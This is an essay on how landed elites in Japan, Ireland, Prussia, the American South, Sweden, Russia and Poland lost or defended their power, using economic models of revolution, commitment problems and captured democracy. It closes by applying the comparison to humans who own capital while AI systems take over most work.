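British landowners kept their estates when the House of Lords lost its veto in 1911. In land reform, a state transfers land, the source of a landed elite's power, from large owners to tenants, labourers or itself. The Chinese Communists took landlords' land as part of a revolution, while landlords in East Germany and Japan lost theirs under foreign occupation after 1945.

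The model explains why an elite might be unable to prevent a revolution like China's. In the example above, the poor would receive 60 in a democracy and 55 after a revolt, so offering them the vote was enough to prevent a revolt. If the rich could transfer only 10 instead of 20, the poor would receive 50 in a democracy and would revolt even if offered the vote. Elites are therefore most at risk of revolution where democracy would do little for the poor.

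The model does not cover occupation. An occupying army can take the land without the landowners' consent or their tenants' support, so landowners have no concession to offer that would make it leave. Even perfectly united landowners could have lost. Occupations are the clearest cases of coercion, but because the landowners had no choice, these cases are little help in working out what they would have done with one.

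South Korea and Taiwan lie in between. Their governments carried out land reform while the Communists were winning in China, partly to prevent something similar at home. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Ch'en Ch'eng, Taiwan's governor at the time, later recalled that the island's villages had shown "marked signs of unrest and instability" and that he had feared the Communists would take advantage.

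Acemoglu and Robinson treat these reforms as a way for elites to avoid democracy. A large enough transfer lets poor families start building wealth, so inequality stops growing and a revolt becomes less attractive. Both countries stayed relatively equal and did not become democracies until much later.

This account combines rulers and landlords into one group, but in South Korea and Taiwan the governments stayed in power while the landlords lost much of their land. In the model, the rich and the rulers are the same people, so they must use their own wealth to make concessions. When they are different people, rulers who fear a revolt can satisfy the poor with other people's property.

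Landowners are safer from their rulers when the rulers need them. The kings of Prussia and the tsars of Russia took many of their officials from landed families, so they had a reason to protect noble estates. A government that does not rely on landowners for its army and officials has less to lose by taking their land, and much to gain if their tenants are close to revolt. It may pay the landowners something, but they have little power to bargain over the price.

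## Did landowners who were compensated keep what they were promised?

Some elites gave up power in exchange for money, government jobs or a smaller share of their old privileges. These cases lie between choice and force, because the elites agreed to the exchange but usually did so because they expected to lose anyway.

Other people offered the elite compensation only because it still had power. Once it gave up that power, they might no longer have a reason to pay. Economists call this a commitment problem. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor face it when the rich offer them temporary payments. People who rely on property rights to support them after AI systems have taken over most work would face it too.

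Suppose a government offers a nobleman £100 a year, starting now, to give up a privilege. The promise is worth

V = s / (1 − β × p)

Here s is the yearly payment, β is again how much he cares about next year compared with this one, and p is the chance that a government that pays this year will also pay next year. If β is 0.95 and the government is certain to pay, the promise is worth £2,000. If there is a 5% chance each year that it will stop for good, the promise is worth about £1,026, and he would do better to take £1,100 in cash. Inflation of 5% a year lowers the value almost as much, to £1,050, even if the government never misses a payment.

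### The end of the Japanese domains

Japan's Meiji government made promises of this kind to an entire ruling class. Before the Restoration of 1868, between 250 and 300 lords, called daimyo, each ruled a domain, taxing its farmers and paying hereditary stipends to their samurai. Samurai had once lived on their own land, but around the start of the seventeenth century the daimyo moved them into towns and taxed the villages directly. The samurai were therefore a landed elite only in a loose sense, because they lived on taxes from land they did not own, and whoever controlled those taxes controlled their income.

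Most leaders of the new government were lower-ranking samurai from two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. In 1871 they abolished all the domains and put their own governors in charge. They expected the daimyo to resist, so before announcing the decision they placed the armies of three domains under the emperor's command. They also let the daimyo keep their private wealth and gave them pensions and titles in a new peerage.

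All the daimyo accepted peacefully. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, cites the historian Hiroki Ochiai, who explains that many were glad to escape their domains' finances. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years'. Only Shimazu Hisamitsu, the ruler of Satsuma, complained publicly, and the government made him an adviser to the cabinet.

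This was a good exchange for most daimyo, who gave up an office that had become a burden and received a secure income and a title. But many of the merchants who had lent money to the domains never got it back.

### From stipends to bonds

The government had also taken over the samurai's stipends, which made up about 30% of its spending. There were about 400,000 samurai households, almost 5% of the population. In 1873 the government created a conscript army, so it no longer needed the samurai to fight. In 1873 and 1874 it offered cash and bonds to samurai who gave up their stipends voluntarily, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it replaced all the remaining stipends with bonds, whether the samurai agreed or not.

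*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) puts the value of the bonds issued in 1876 at 174 million yen. Earlier payments brought the total to 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income. The government cut the largest stipends the most. The poorest samurai received almost as much in interest as they had in stipends, while anyone with a stipend of more than 70,000 yen received interest worth only a quarter of it.

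Even so, most samurai could not live on the interest, because their stipends had been small to begin with. Four major revolts broke out within a year. The last and largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in which more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, a Restoration leader who had since left the government. The vast majority of samurai never joined the revolts, and the rebels in different regions did not coordinate, which made it easier for the government to defeat them one at a time.

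The government eventually paid what it owed on the bonds. It finished redeeming those that paid 7% interest, which made up 62% of the issue, in 1891, and the rest by 1906. But prices rose quickly after 1876, so the interest bought less, and Basco and Tang suggest that samurai may have doubted whether the government would pay at all. Many lost their bonds through speculation. Prices fell in the 1880s, which would have restored some of the value for people who still held their bonds, but families that had sold early could have gained very little.

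### New jobs for useful samurai

Yamada argues that the Meiji government kept the peace mainly by finding new roles for the most capable members of the old elite, a policy he calls "elite redeployment". The government tried to put samurai with money or skills to work, and did less for the rest. Many authoritarian governments instead buy off dangerous opponents by letting them live at public expense.

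About 30% of former samurai found work in the new state, and at first they held nearly 80% of its jobs. The government was building a modern administration and needed people who already knew how to run a local one. Others became teachers. The government also lent money to samurai who wanted to start businesses. Of 342 projects it supported, 46% did well financially, 19% did badly and the rest fell in between. By one estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from government work or business.

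The best jobs often went to people who could have led a rebellion. Without them, the poorer samurai had no allies with the skills and connections to challenge the government. The new jobs also separated officials from their former lords and followers, making it harder for them to organise. The policy worked by dividing the elite, since a samurai with a good post had no reason to risk it for neighbours who had lost their stipends.

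The business loans illustrate the commitment problem. The government let the programme end in 1890, by which time the former samurai no longer seemed capable of acting together against it. Samurai officials and teachers were in a stronger position, because the government still needed their work after it had stopped fearing their class.

Yamada's account leaves some doubt about how much redeployment contributed to the peace. The government had a loyal army with modern weapons, and it might have defeated the rebels even if fewer samurai had found jobs. It also cut the land tax in 1877, partly to discourage rural landlords from supporting the samurai. But the jobs help explain why so few samurai rebelled.

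### Bonds into bank shares

Government bonds were another way to keep the samurai loyal. A samurai who owned them would lose his income if the government fell, as the economist Saumitra Jha pointed out in an interview, Stanford GSB's *Saumitra Jha* (2012). Jha has studied this effect with Mitchener and Takashima.

The government also let people use the bonds to set up banks. Under an 1876 law, a new national bank could hold 80% of its capital in government bonds. Samurai supplied most of the bonds, and commoners supplied the remaining 20% of the capital in currency. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. Many of them lent to merchants in the castle towns where samurai lived, so samurai shareholders profited from peaceful local trade and lost money in a revolt.

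The daimyo and other nobles had their own bank, founded in 1877. *Promoting development in ethnically divided societies* (Jha 2025) reports that its capital was comparable to that of all the other national banks combined. The bank invested in railways and lent the government money to suppress revolts by the samurai, who had once served the daimyo.

Owning bonds gave samurai a reason to support the government, but it did not in itself give the government a reason to pay them. The banks may have provided that reason, because a default would have wiped out most of the capital of a banking system the government had just created. The government would also have struggled to borrow again, since it avoided foreign loans for fear that they would lead to colonisation. Samurai who held their bonds through a bank were therefore safer than they would have been with a simple promise of a pension.

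Most samurai did not benefit in this way. Only 27% of the bonds by value went into national banks. According to Jha's 2012 talk *Swords into Bank Shares*, about 29,000 former samurai and nobles owned 30.6 million yen of bank stock in 1878, while commoners owned 8.9 million yen. About 311,000 samurai had received bonds, so fewer than one in ten owned any bank stock. The nobles probably owned a large part of the 30.6 million yen, given the size of their bank.

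It is also hard to tell how much the banks contributed to peace. The violent revolts ended just as the banks were spreading, which is what Jha's theory predicts. But the army had just defeated the largest revolt, and that alone could have discouraged others. The banks also opened too late to explain why most samurai did not revolt in 1876.

### How Irish landlords sold their estates

Irish landlords got better terms than the samurai and came closer to selling by choice. From 1879 their tenants organised against them, demanding lower rents and often refusing to pay. Banks became unwilling to lend against land, so landlords who wanted to sell could hardly find buyers. Parliament passed several acts to help tenants buy their farms, the most important of which was the Wyndham Act of 1903.

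Under this act the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms, and they repaid it over about 68 years. *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) explains that the government paid landlords in cash, not in government stock as under earlier acts. It also gave each seller a bonus of 12% of the price. The tenants' yearly repayments were lower than their old rents, so the government found a price both sides could accept, largely by using public money and credit.

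The average price was 22 times the yearly rent, according to the encyclopedia article *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*. A landlord with £1,000 a year in rent would have received £22,000 and a bonus of £2,640. If he invested it all at 3.5%, the return Wyndham had in mind, he would have earned about £862 a year. That is less than his rent, but he would no longer have had to pay an agent or chase unpaid rent.

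*Where have all the landlords gone*, by the historian Tony McCarthy in the Irish Farmers Journal, reports that over 5,000 of the remaining 7,000 landlords sold between 1903 and 1914. The law did not force them to sell, but some had little choice. When Lord Clonbrock refused to sell all of his 28,000 acres, his tenants demanded lower rents and drove cattle off his grazing farms. By 1909 he had to give in, though he received £250,000, according to Advertiser.ie's *Britain washed its hands of the Irish landlord class*.

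Irish landlords also sold while they still had some political power. In 1903 the House of Lords could veto laws, many Irish landlords had relatives or allies there, and the Conservatives were in office, which probably helps explain why the terms were so generous. The terms got worse in 1909. The government was struggling to raise enough cash, so an act that year replaced cash payments with land stock paying 3%. Landlords who had sold early were unaffected because they had already been paid.

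### What happened to the Irish landlords' money

Paying landlords in cash solved the commitment problem, because they did not have to trust the government to keep paying them. But it did not guarantee that they would stay rich. Many estates had large mortgages, and their owners used much of the money to pay off old debts, according to The Irish Times' *Fall of the 'big house'*.

McCarthy found that many of the others took the advice of their solicitors and stockbrokers and bought government and city bonds and railway and utility debt, which paid a fixed income and seemed very safe. Prices had not risen much for almost a century. Then inflation returned with the First World War, and by the end of the war a fixed income of £862 would have bought only about half as much. Some families sold investments to maintain their standard of living. Road transport reduced the value of railway stocks, and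 the crash of 1929 and higher death duties further reduced the families' wealth.

The same inflation helped the tenants who had bought the land, because their repayments were fixed in money while the prices of their crops rose. The landlords might have done better if they had put more of their money into shares in growing companies, but few people at the time would have called that prudent. Some landlords had also been so heavily in debt that they had little to invest.

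### Japan's landlords after 1945

Inflation did far more harm to Japanese landlords, whom the government forced to sell much of their land under the American occupation. The government based the price on the cost of rice and farming in the autumn of 1945, and kept using the same formula through severe inflation until the spring of 1949.

*The Japanese Land Reform* reports that the official price of 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen to 4,600 yen. A payment that would have bought 100 sacks of rice at the first price would have bought only about three at the second. Landlords who were paid early lost less if they spent the money quickly or bought something that kept its value. This was not easy, though. In February 1946, the government froze bank deposits to help control inflation, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance.

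The inflation began when officials spent huge sums in the weeks after Japan's surrender, and prices almost quadrupled between September 1945 and March 1946, according to *Japan's Postwar Economy*. The government does not seem to have started it in order to cheat landlords. But Parliament passed the main land reform law in October 1946, when the inflation was already obvious. The government could have raised its payments in line with the price of rice but chose not to. It sold the land to tenants at similar prices, so any increase would have meant charging tenants more or paying the difference itself.

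Japan's landlords had no way to make the government reconsider. The occupation authorities wanted the reform, the tenants had the votes, and the government did not need landlords to run the country. The samurai had also faced inflation after they gave up their stipends, but the Meiji government still needed many of them as officials, and it needed the banks that held their bonds. The landlords of 1946 had only a legal right to be paid, which the government could honour with money that inflation had made almost worthless.

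Irish landlords did much better because they had their money before the inflation began and could decide what to do with it. An elite that can insist on cash still depends on later governments not to tax or inflate it away, but it at least has a chance to move the money into something safer, which a price fixed years in advance doesn't allow. Land would have protected both groups against inflation better than either form of compensation, but they had to give it up.

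### The last hereditary peers

Most British hereditary peers lost their seats in Parliament in 1999, when a Labour government with a large majority in the Commons decided to remove them. Since 1911 the House of Lords had been able only to delay most laws, but the Conservatives were the largest party there and could have held up the rest of the government's programme. The peers bargained, and up to 92 of them stayed as part of a compromise. When one of them left, an election among hereditary peers usually chose a replacement.

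The arrangement was supposed to last only until a fuller reform of the House. That reform never came, so the peers kept their seats for more than 26 years. The arrangement lasted partly because changing it required a new law, which the peers themselves could help to delay. For a long time, no government thought passing one was worth the trouble.

A new Labour government introduced a bill in September 2024 to remove the remaining hereditary peers from the House of Lords. The bill became law in March 2026, and the peers lost their seats on 29 April. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) describes an earlier deal in which the government ensured the bill could pass the Lords by agreeing to make some hereditary peers life peers, who can sit in the House until they die or retire but cannot pass their seats to their heirs.

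The government announced three of these life peerages in December 2025 and another 26 on 12 May 2026. Based on figures in a House of Lords Library briefing, they allowed 29 of the 85 hereditary peers who still had seats in March to stay, 15 of them Conservatives. The leader of the Lords said the opposition relied heavily on the experience of hereditary peers, especially as spokespeople and on committees. Some of those who stayed were useful to their parties, as the samurai officials had been to the Meiji government.

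Most of the peers had to trust the government, because the bill became law almost two months before the government announced the 26 names. The government kept its promise. It gave up little by granting the peerages, and it still needed the Lords to pass its other bills, so it had good reason not to anger the opposition there. A government that expected never to deal with the Lords again might have been less likely to keep its promise.

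But the peers got less from each bargain than from the one before. The power to delay bills that they kept in 1911 helped them keep 92 seats in 1999, and those seats helped them get 29 life peerages in 2026. One went to the Duke of Wellington, whose ancestor persuaded the Lords to accept the repeal of the Corn Laws. The current duke can keep his seat for life, but his heir will not inherit it.

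## Could united landowners have kept their power?

Unlike British peers, landowners in Prussia and the American South mostly refused to bargain. Both groups stayed fairly united, and they influenced who could vote until well into the twentieth century. Their history is the nearest thing to a test of what British landowners might have achieved by resisting together.

### Prussia's three-class franchise

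Prussia was by far the largest state in the German Empire and had its own parliament. Ziblatt (2008) reports in *Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization* that after the revolutions of 1848–49, Prussian officials designed a voting system to, in their words, "generate Conservative votes".

Nearly all men over 24 could vote, but officials in each district ranked them by how much tax they paid. The richest men, who together paid a third of the tax, formed the first class. Those who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the members of parliament. In 1888 the first class contained on average 3.6% of voters and the third class 85.6%, so one vote in the first class counted as much as about 24 in the third.

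Social Democrats won no seats in the Prussian lower house until 1908, according to an article on VoxEU. In elections to the national Reichstag, where every man's vote counted equally, they won 34.8% of the vote in January 1912 and became the largest party. They had six of the 437 seats in the Prussian lower house.

The Junkers also had a lot of control over the countryside east of the Elbe. Prussians voted in public, so an estate owner could see how his labourers voted. Farm workers had no legal right to strike until 1918, and on many estates the owner was also the local government. Some historians now think the Junkers had less control over villagers than this suggests.

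The franchise gave extra votes to whoever paid the most tax, whether or not they owned land. Becker and Hornung (2019), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, studied all the recorded votes in the Prussian parliament from 1867 to 1903. Members from districts where votes were more unequal tended to vote more liberally, especially where there was large-scale industry. The Junkers therefore shared the system's benefits with rich industrialists, who were also their allies over the grain tariff.

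### The vote of May 1912

Between 1849 and 1912, members of the Prussian lower house introduced seventeen bills to reform or abolish the three-class franchise. The last came closest to passing, losing by 158 votes to 188 on 20 May 1912. All the votes against it came from two conservative parties, and none of their members voted for it.

Even this united group needed help to defeat the bill. Just before the vote, 47 members of parties that supported reform left the chamber. If they had voted with their parties, the bill would have passed by 205 to 188, though it would still have needed the approval of the conservative upper house and the king.

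Ziblatt tested whether land inequality explained how members voted. He used an 1895 farm census to calculate a Gini coefficient for each of Prussia's 276 constituencies. This measure is 0 if all farms are the same size and approaches 1 if a few farms have nearly all the land. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. In otherwise average constituencies, the estimated chance that a member would support reform fell from at least 90% where land was most equal to 10% or less where it was most unequal.

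Nearly all of this fall came at the two extremes. In the middle 60% of constituencies, the level of inequality made hardly any difference. The overall effect was statistically significant only when Ziblatt fitted a complicated curve rather than a straight line. The census counted farms rather than owners, so it measures landownership imperfectly. The result supports the view that great estates obstructed reform, but it depends heavily on the most unequal districts.

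Politicians' own electoral prospects also affected how they voted. Members could see how they would do under reform by comparing the Prussian results with the Reichstag results for almost the same districts. The estimated chance of supporting the bill rose from 8% for those with the most to lose to 54% for those with the least. British MPs in 1867 had no similar way to predict how new voters would behave, which may have made it easier for them to risk extending the vote.

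Landowners could also influence people who were free to vote against them. *Stalled Democratization*, by Walter, Thoma and Emmenegger, studies the 1875 and 1877 Swiss referendums on extending the vote. It uses the climate's suitability for wheat to isolate the effect of land inequality, and finds that ordinary voters were less likely to support the extension where land was more unequally owned.

### How Southern planters regained control

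The planters of the American South lost the Civil War in 1865 and their slaves with it, but most kept their land. President Andrew Johnson blocked plans to give freed families 40 acres each. Congressman George Washington Julian asked what use abolishing slavery would be if "the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain".

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes how the planters rebuilt their control over labour. In 1865 Alabama passed a Black Code that punished people without work as vagrants and made it illegal to "entice" labourers away from their employers. Planters also used Ku Klux Klan terror to keep black workers in the cotton fields. In five counties of western Alabama, 18 of the 25 largest landholders in 1870 were still from families in the 1860 planter elite.

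Congress overruled the Southern states in 1867 and gave black men there the vote. For a few years they helped elect Republican governments, with federal troops to protect them. The last of these governments fell when the troops withdrew in 1877. Southern states then introduced poll taxes and literacy tests to stop black people from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

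This system depended on white unity. If white Southerners had split between two strong parties, each party would have been tempted to appeal to black voters, as British parties competed for the support of urban workers. The Democrats prevented this by making the South a one-party region. Many poorer white people supported them, although the poll taxes also stopped some poorer white people from voting.

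Planters' pursuit of cheap labour harmed the whole South. Southern states spent little on schools, partly because educated workers were more likely to leave. By 1900 all but two states outside the South had made schooling compulsory, while in the South only Kentucky had. Average income in the South fell from about 70% of the national average before the Civil War to about half after it, and stayed there until the 1940s. Black Southerners suffered most, since they also lived under segregation and the threat of lynching.

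The system began to break down when planters needed fewer workers. Machines picked hardly any cotton in the 1940s but half the crop in the main cotton states by the end of the 1950s. Large numbers of black Southerners moved north during the same period. The civil rights movement organised boycotts and sit-ins, and in 1965 Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which gave black voters federal protection. By then planters had less reason to fight for control of labour and were less likely to win.

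### Captured democracy

Using the South as an example, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite that loses formal power has reason to invest more in informal power, such as lobbying, control of parties or hired violence. It may invest so much more that policy hardly changes.

In their model, a landed elite wants laws that keep wages low, and the citizens want a free labour market. The elite gets its way if

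k × S > d + c

Here S is what the elite spends on informal power, k is how much power each pound buys, and d is the advantage democracy gives citizens. The last term, c, is how well citizens are organised, which varies unpredictably from year to year.

Suppose that k is 2 and that, before democracy, d is zero. If the elite spends £30, it gets its way whenever c is below 60. Democracy then raises d to 20. If the elite still spends £30, it gets its way only when c is below 40, but if it spends £40, the threshold returns to 60. In the basic model, the elite does spend the extra £10, because it gains as much from low wages as before and so finds it worth paying to restore its old chances.

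The model allows for free riding, so a small elite does better than a large one, as Olson's theory predicts. The elite only has to be better organised than the citizens, not perfectly united.

Democracy can even make wage laws favour the elite more often, if abolishing democracy is harder than influencing its laws. The elite then has a second reason to spend, since a large enough effort might bring back the old regime. Suppose this leads it to spend £45. It now gets its way on wages whenever c is below 70, which is more often than before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. They acknowledge that the result depends on particular mathematical assumptions, and they offer their historical cases as illustrations rather than tests.

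In the model, capture can end in three ways. Democracy may give citizens an advantage too large for the elite to overcome. Laws against violence and electoral fraud may reduce how much power the elite can buy with each pound. Or the elite may gain less from cheap labour, as happened to planters once they had machines. The last two changes came to the South at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

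### Constitutions that protect outgoing elites

Elites can also protect themselves before they give up power by writing the rules of the democracy that follows. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) found that 66% of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited a constitution written under a dictatorship. Common protections include seats for unelected members, immunity from prosecution, and rules that require more than a simple majority to change certain laws. Some elites accept democracy on these terms because, under a dictatorship, a new ruler may seize their property or kill them.

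Sweden's nobles gave up their own chamber of parliament in the 1860s, but the rich kept control of the new upper house. Local and provincial councils elected its members, and a rich man could cast up to 5,000 votes in local elections. By the early 1900s, Liberals and Social Democrats had a majority in the lower house and wanted equal votes for all men. Arvid Lindman, the Conservative prime minister, decided to introduce a reform while his party could still control the terms.

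In 1909 his government extended the vote for the lower house to most men, doubling the electorate to about a million. It also introduced proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, to keep Conservatives from losing nearly everywhere. It cut the maximum number of votes one voter could cast in local elections from 5,000 to 40, but members of the upper house still needed property worth 50,000 kronor.

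In 1918 the upper house vetoed further reform. That November, revolution broke out in Germany, and Swedish Conservatives feared it would spread. They agreed to give women the vote and to end the extra votes for the rich. Most of these changes were in force by 1921, so the strongest protections lasted only about a decade.

Weaker protections for the elite lasted much longer. Sweden did not abolish its upper house until 1970, and Albertus and Menaldo classify the country as an "elite-biased" democracy until it adopted a new constitution in 1974, though they accept that an earlier date is possible. An earlier date seems better, because the share of income going to the richest tenth of Swedes fell from 36% in 1935 to 29% in 1954, while the upper house still existed. Proportional representation is also a doubtful example of elite bias, because it gave the Conservatives influence roughly in proportion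 to their votes.

Chile is a more recent case, though the elite there was the army and its business allies rather than landowners. Earlier governments had already broken up most of the great estates. In 1980, ten years before it handed over power, General Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote a constitution that reserved some Senate seats for appointed members. The regime also designed an electoral system with two seats in each district. The largest coalition needed twice as many votes as the runner-up to win both, so a coalition with just over a third of the vote could win half the seats. Chile removed the appointed senators in 2005 and replaced the electoral system in 2015. But voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so an amended version of Pinochet's remains in force.

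### When rulers block new technology

Junkers and planters fought over votes and labour, but an elite could also try to stop the economic changes that created its rivals. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask when a ruler would block such changes, even though a richer country would bring him more tax revenue.

In their model, new technology increases output but disrupts society, which makes the ruler easier to replace. Industry might enrich a rival group, for example, or bring discontented workers together in cities. In a simplified version, the ruler adopts the technology if

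g × p > q

where g is how many times larger output becomes, p is his chance of keeping power if he adopts the technology, and q is his chance if he blocks it. The table shows three rulers who could each increase output by 20%, so g is 1.2.

| Ruler's position | p (adopts) | q (blocks) | g × p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 50% | 30% | 60% | Adopts |
| Some security | 70% | 90% | 84% | Blocks |
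| Complete security | 100% | 100% | 120% | Adopts |

A ruler facing strong competition adopts the technology because people would otherwise replace him with someone who will. A completely secure ruler has nothing to fear from it. A ruler between these extremes is safe as long as nothing changes, so he blocks the technology. He is even more likely to block it if he gets a large income from land, because he would lose that income along with his power.

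A foreign threat can change the mind of the ruler with some security. Suppose he has a 5% chance of losing his country to an invader if he modernises and a 20% chance if he does not. His 84% with the technology then falls to about 80%, and his 90% without it falls to 72%, so he now adopts it.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British landowners accepted industry because they were secure, and that German landowners came to accept it once they had allied with industrialists. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Prussian officials had been suspicious of railways, and some Junkers had opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism.

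It is hard to measure how secure a ruler was without looking at what he did. The Austrian emperor and the Russian tsar faced no elections and had large armies, so one could easily have judged them completely secure and wrongly predicted that they would welcome industry. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history speculative.

### Railways in Austria and Russia

There is good evidence that these two rulers feared economic change. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria's first steam line opened in 1837, two years after his death. His officials also worried that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas.

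Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, allowed only a few railways. His government feared that industry would concentrate rebellious workers in cities and that railways would let them move around. Russian landowners also had little to gain from industry, since most lived on the labour of serfs and few had commercial interests.

Austria-Hungary and Russia both fell behind. On a scale where British industrial output per person in 1900 is 100, Britain was at 64 in 1860, Germany at 15, Austria-Hungary at 11 and Russia at 8. By 1913 Germany had reached 85, but Austria-Hungary only 32 and Russia 20. These figures do not show how much of the delay the rulers caused. Italy and Spain were about as far behind as Austria-Hungary in 1860, and poor education and long distances also held Russia back.

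The uprisings of 1848 ended the resistance in Austria. The government then freed the peasants from their duties to their lords and began to promote industry. In Russia, the change came from abroad.

### How the Crimean War ended serfdom

Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, mostly on Russian soil. They brought soldiers and supplies by steamship, while Russia had no railway south of Moscow. Nicholas died during the war. His son, Alexander II, concluded that Russia had to modernise to remain a great power, and began building railways on a large scale.

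In 1861 Alexander II freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs. Serfdom had made it hard to build a modern army. Other powers trained men for a few years and then sent them home as reserves, but Russian officials did not want to send trained soldiers back into serfdom. Alexander also feared revolt, and warned nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. The Crimean War made delay look much more dangerous, though it was not the only reason for emancipation.

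Many nobles opposed the reform. They won better terms, keeping much of the land and receiving compensation for the rest, but they could not stop it. The tsar had protected serfdom because he relied on the nobles to run the country, and he stopped when serfdom threatened the country's ability to fight. Japan's rulers felt a similar fear after American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

Industry then brought some of the dangers Nicholas had feared. Workers in the new factories played a large part in the revolution of 1905, and again in 1917, when Russia was losing another war. Within months, nobles lost their land and remaining privileges. Holding back industry had probably delayed this threat, but it also left Russia too weak to avoid reform. No agreement among Russian nobles could have stopped Britain and France from industrialising. Rivalry between states could undo attempts to hold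 back AI in the same way.

### Poland's veto

Polish nobles had been even more successful than Russian ones at protecting themselves from their government. They elected their kings. Under a rule called the liberum veto, any member of the Sejm, the Polish parliament, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A member first used the veto to break up a session in 1652. It protected each noble from taxes and reforms he disliked, without nobles having to organise.

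The veto also made Poland almost impossible to govern. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session of the Sejm passed any laws. The Sejm had limited the army to 24,000 men in 1717, while Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 by 1740. Foreign governments could stop a reform by bribing one member, and Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto because it kept Poland weak.

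Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of Poland-Lithuania in 1772. The shock helped reformers pass a constitution in 1791 that abolished the veto, but a group of powerful nobles asked Russia to help them overturn the constitution. Russia invaded, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided up what was left of the country.

This was an unusual collective action failure. Polish nobles shared an interest in an army that could defend them, but each could block the taxes to pay for it. Many kept their estates under foreign rule, but they lost the state they had governed.

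### How much time did resistance buy?

The table compares how long these elites kept what they were defending, and what finally ended it.

| Elite | What it defended | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian Junkers | Weighted votes | 1849–1918 | Defeat in war, then revolution |
| Southern planters | White one-party rule and cheap labour | 1877 to the 1960s | Domestic change, backed by federal law |
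| Swedish upper classes | Extra votes and an upper house for the rich | 1909–21, in part until 1970 | Domestic reform, hastened by revolution in Germany |
| Austrian nobles | Peasants' labour duties | Until 1848 | Revolution at home |
| Russian nobles | Serfdom, then other privileges | 1861 for serfdom, 1917 for the rest | Defeat in war, then war and revolution |
| Polish nobles | Each member's veto | 1652–1791 | Domestic reform, then partition |

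Resistance could clearly delay change for decades. The South is the strongest case, because planters regained control after losing a war and kept it for most of a century. They had two advantages that few elites have had. They lived inside a powerful country that defended them against foreign states, and for a long time that country chose not to interfere with them.

It is harder to say whether unity helped the Junkers more than division hurt British landowners. British landowners kept formal power for about ninety years after industry overtook farming, and the Junkers for only about thirty. But Germany lost the First World War, and the Junkers might have held on for many more years in peacetime. The Prussian lower house was still rejecting equal votes in May 1918, six months before the monarchy fell.

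The Junkers' final losses were also much worse than those of British landowners. They kept their estates after 1918 and had a powerful friend in Paul von Hindenburg, president from 1925 and a landowner himself. In 1945 Soviet occupation authorities and their German allies seized all private estates of more than 100 hectares in eastern Germany without compensation. Further east, the Junkers lost their land when Poland and the Soviet Union took over that territory. British landowners gave up their veto in 1911, but many of their descendants still own the land.

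## How far does the comparison carry over to humans and AI?

Many British landed families still own their estates but no longer govern. Beren Millidge expects the same to happen to humanity. In his scenario, AI peacefully takes over more and more work while people own all the capital, meaning land, machines and everything else that production needs apart from labour. He thinks nearly everyone could become far richer, but humanity's share of the economy would still shrink towards zero. He gives five reasons for this, which he also uses to explain why landowners lost their position in the Industrial Revolution.

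### Why owning the old capital was not enough

The Industrial Revolution created new forms of capital. Farmland earned a steady return that varied little from one estate to the next. Factories were riskier but could earn far more, and successful manufacturers could build more of them, while landowners could create little new land. People who started with modest savings could therefore overtake families who had been rich for centuries. Millidge thinks computing power, AI systems, and other kinds of capital that nobody can predict could have a similar effect.

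Many people's savings today look more like farmland than factories. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and in 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a cheap house plays no part in making computers or robots, so its owner would gain little from automation.

Owners could try to avoid this problem by buying a small part of every business, much as an index fund buys shares in every large listed company. Millidge doubts that anyone could do this for a whole economy in the middle of such a change. Most of the growth comes from new firms, and the public cannot invest in many of them. Some never need investors, because they can pay for a second factory with the profits from the first. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has also risen from 8%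 in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. In Britain, the law of entail also stopped many landowners from selling land to buy shares.

Newcomers can keep some of the new wealth even when they need something the old owners have. Suppose a field rents for £50 a year as farmland, but a manufacturer could make £500 a year from a mill on it. A landowner who knew this could charge him nearly £500. But a landowner who knows more about wheat than cotton might ask for £100, leaving the manufacturer £400. If his neighbours have suitable fields too, competition will keep the rent closer to £50. Landowners who leased out their coal had a similar problem, since the mining company kept whatever it earned beyond the agreed payment. Farm rents had been easier to set, because everybody knew roughly what a field could produce.

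Owning a business is also different from controlling it. Someone with shares in 500 companies cannot follow any of them closely, while each company's managers know it well and depend on it for their living. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AIs that work faster than the owners and know more. People might then keep their formal power as shareholders long after losing most of their influence over their companies.

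### How quickly small leaks add up

Millidge's remaining reason is that growth turns small leaks into large ones. Newcomers who keep 1% of the economy in one round of growth can invest it in the next. If the old owners start with everything and lose a fraction l of their share in each round, then after n rounds they have this share left:

(1 − l)^n

| Loss per round | Rounds until half is left | Share left after 100 rounds |
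|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 690 | 90% |
| 1% | About 70 | 37% |
| 10% | About 7 | Less than 0.01% |

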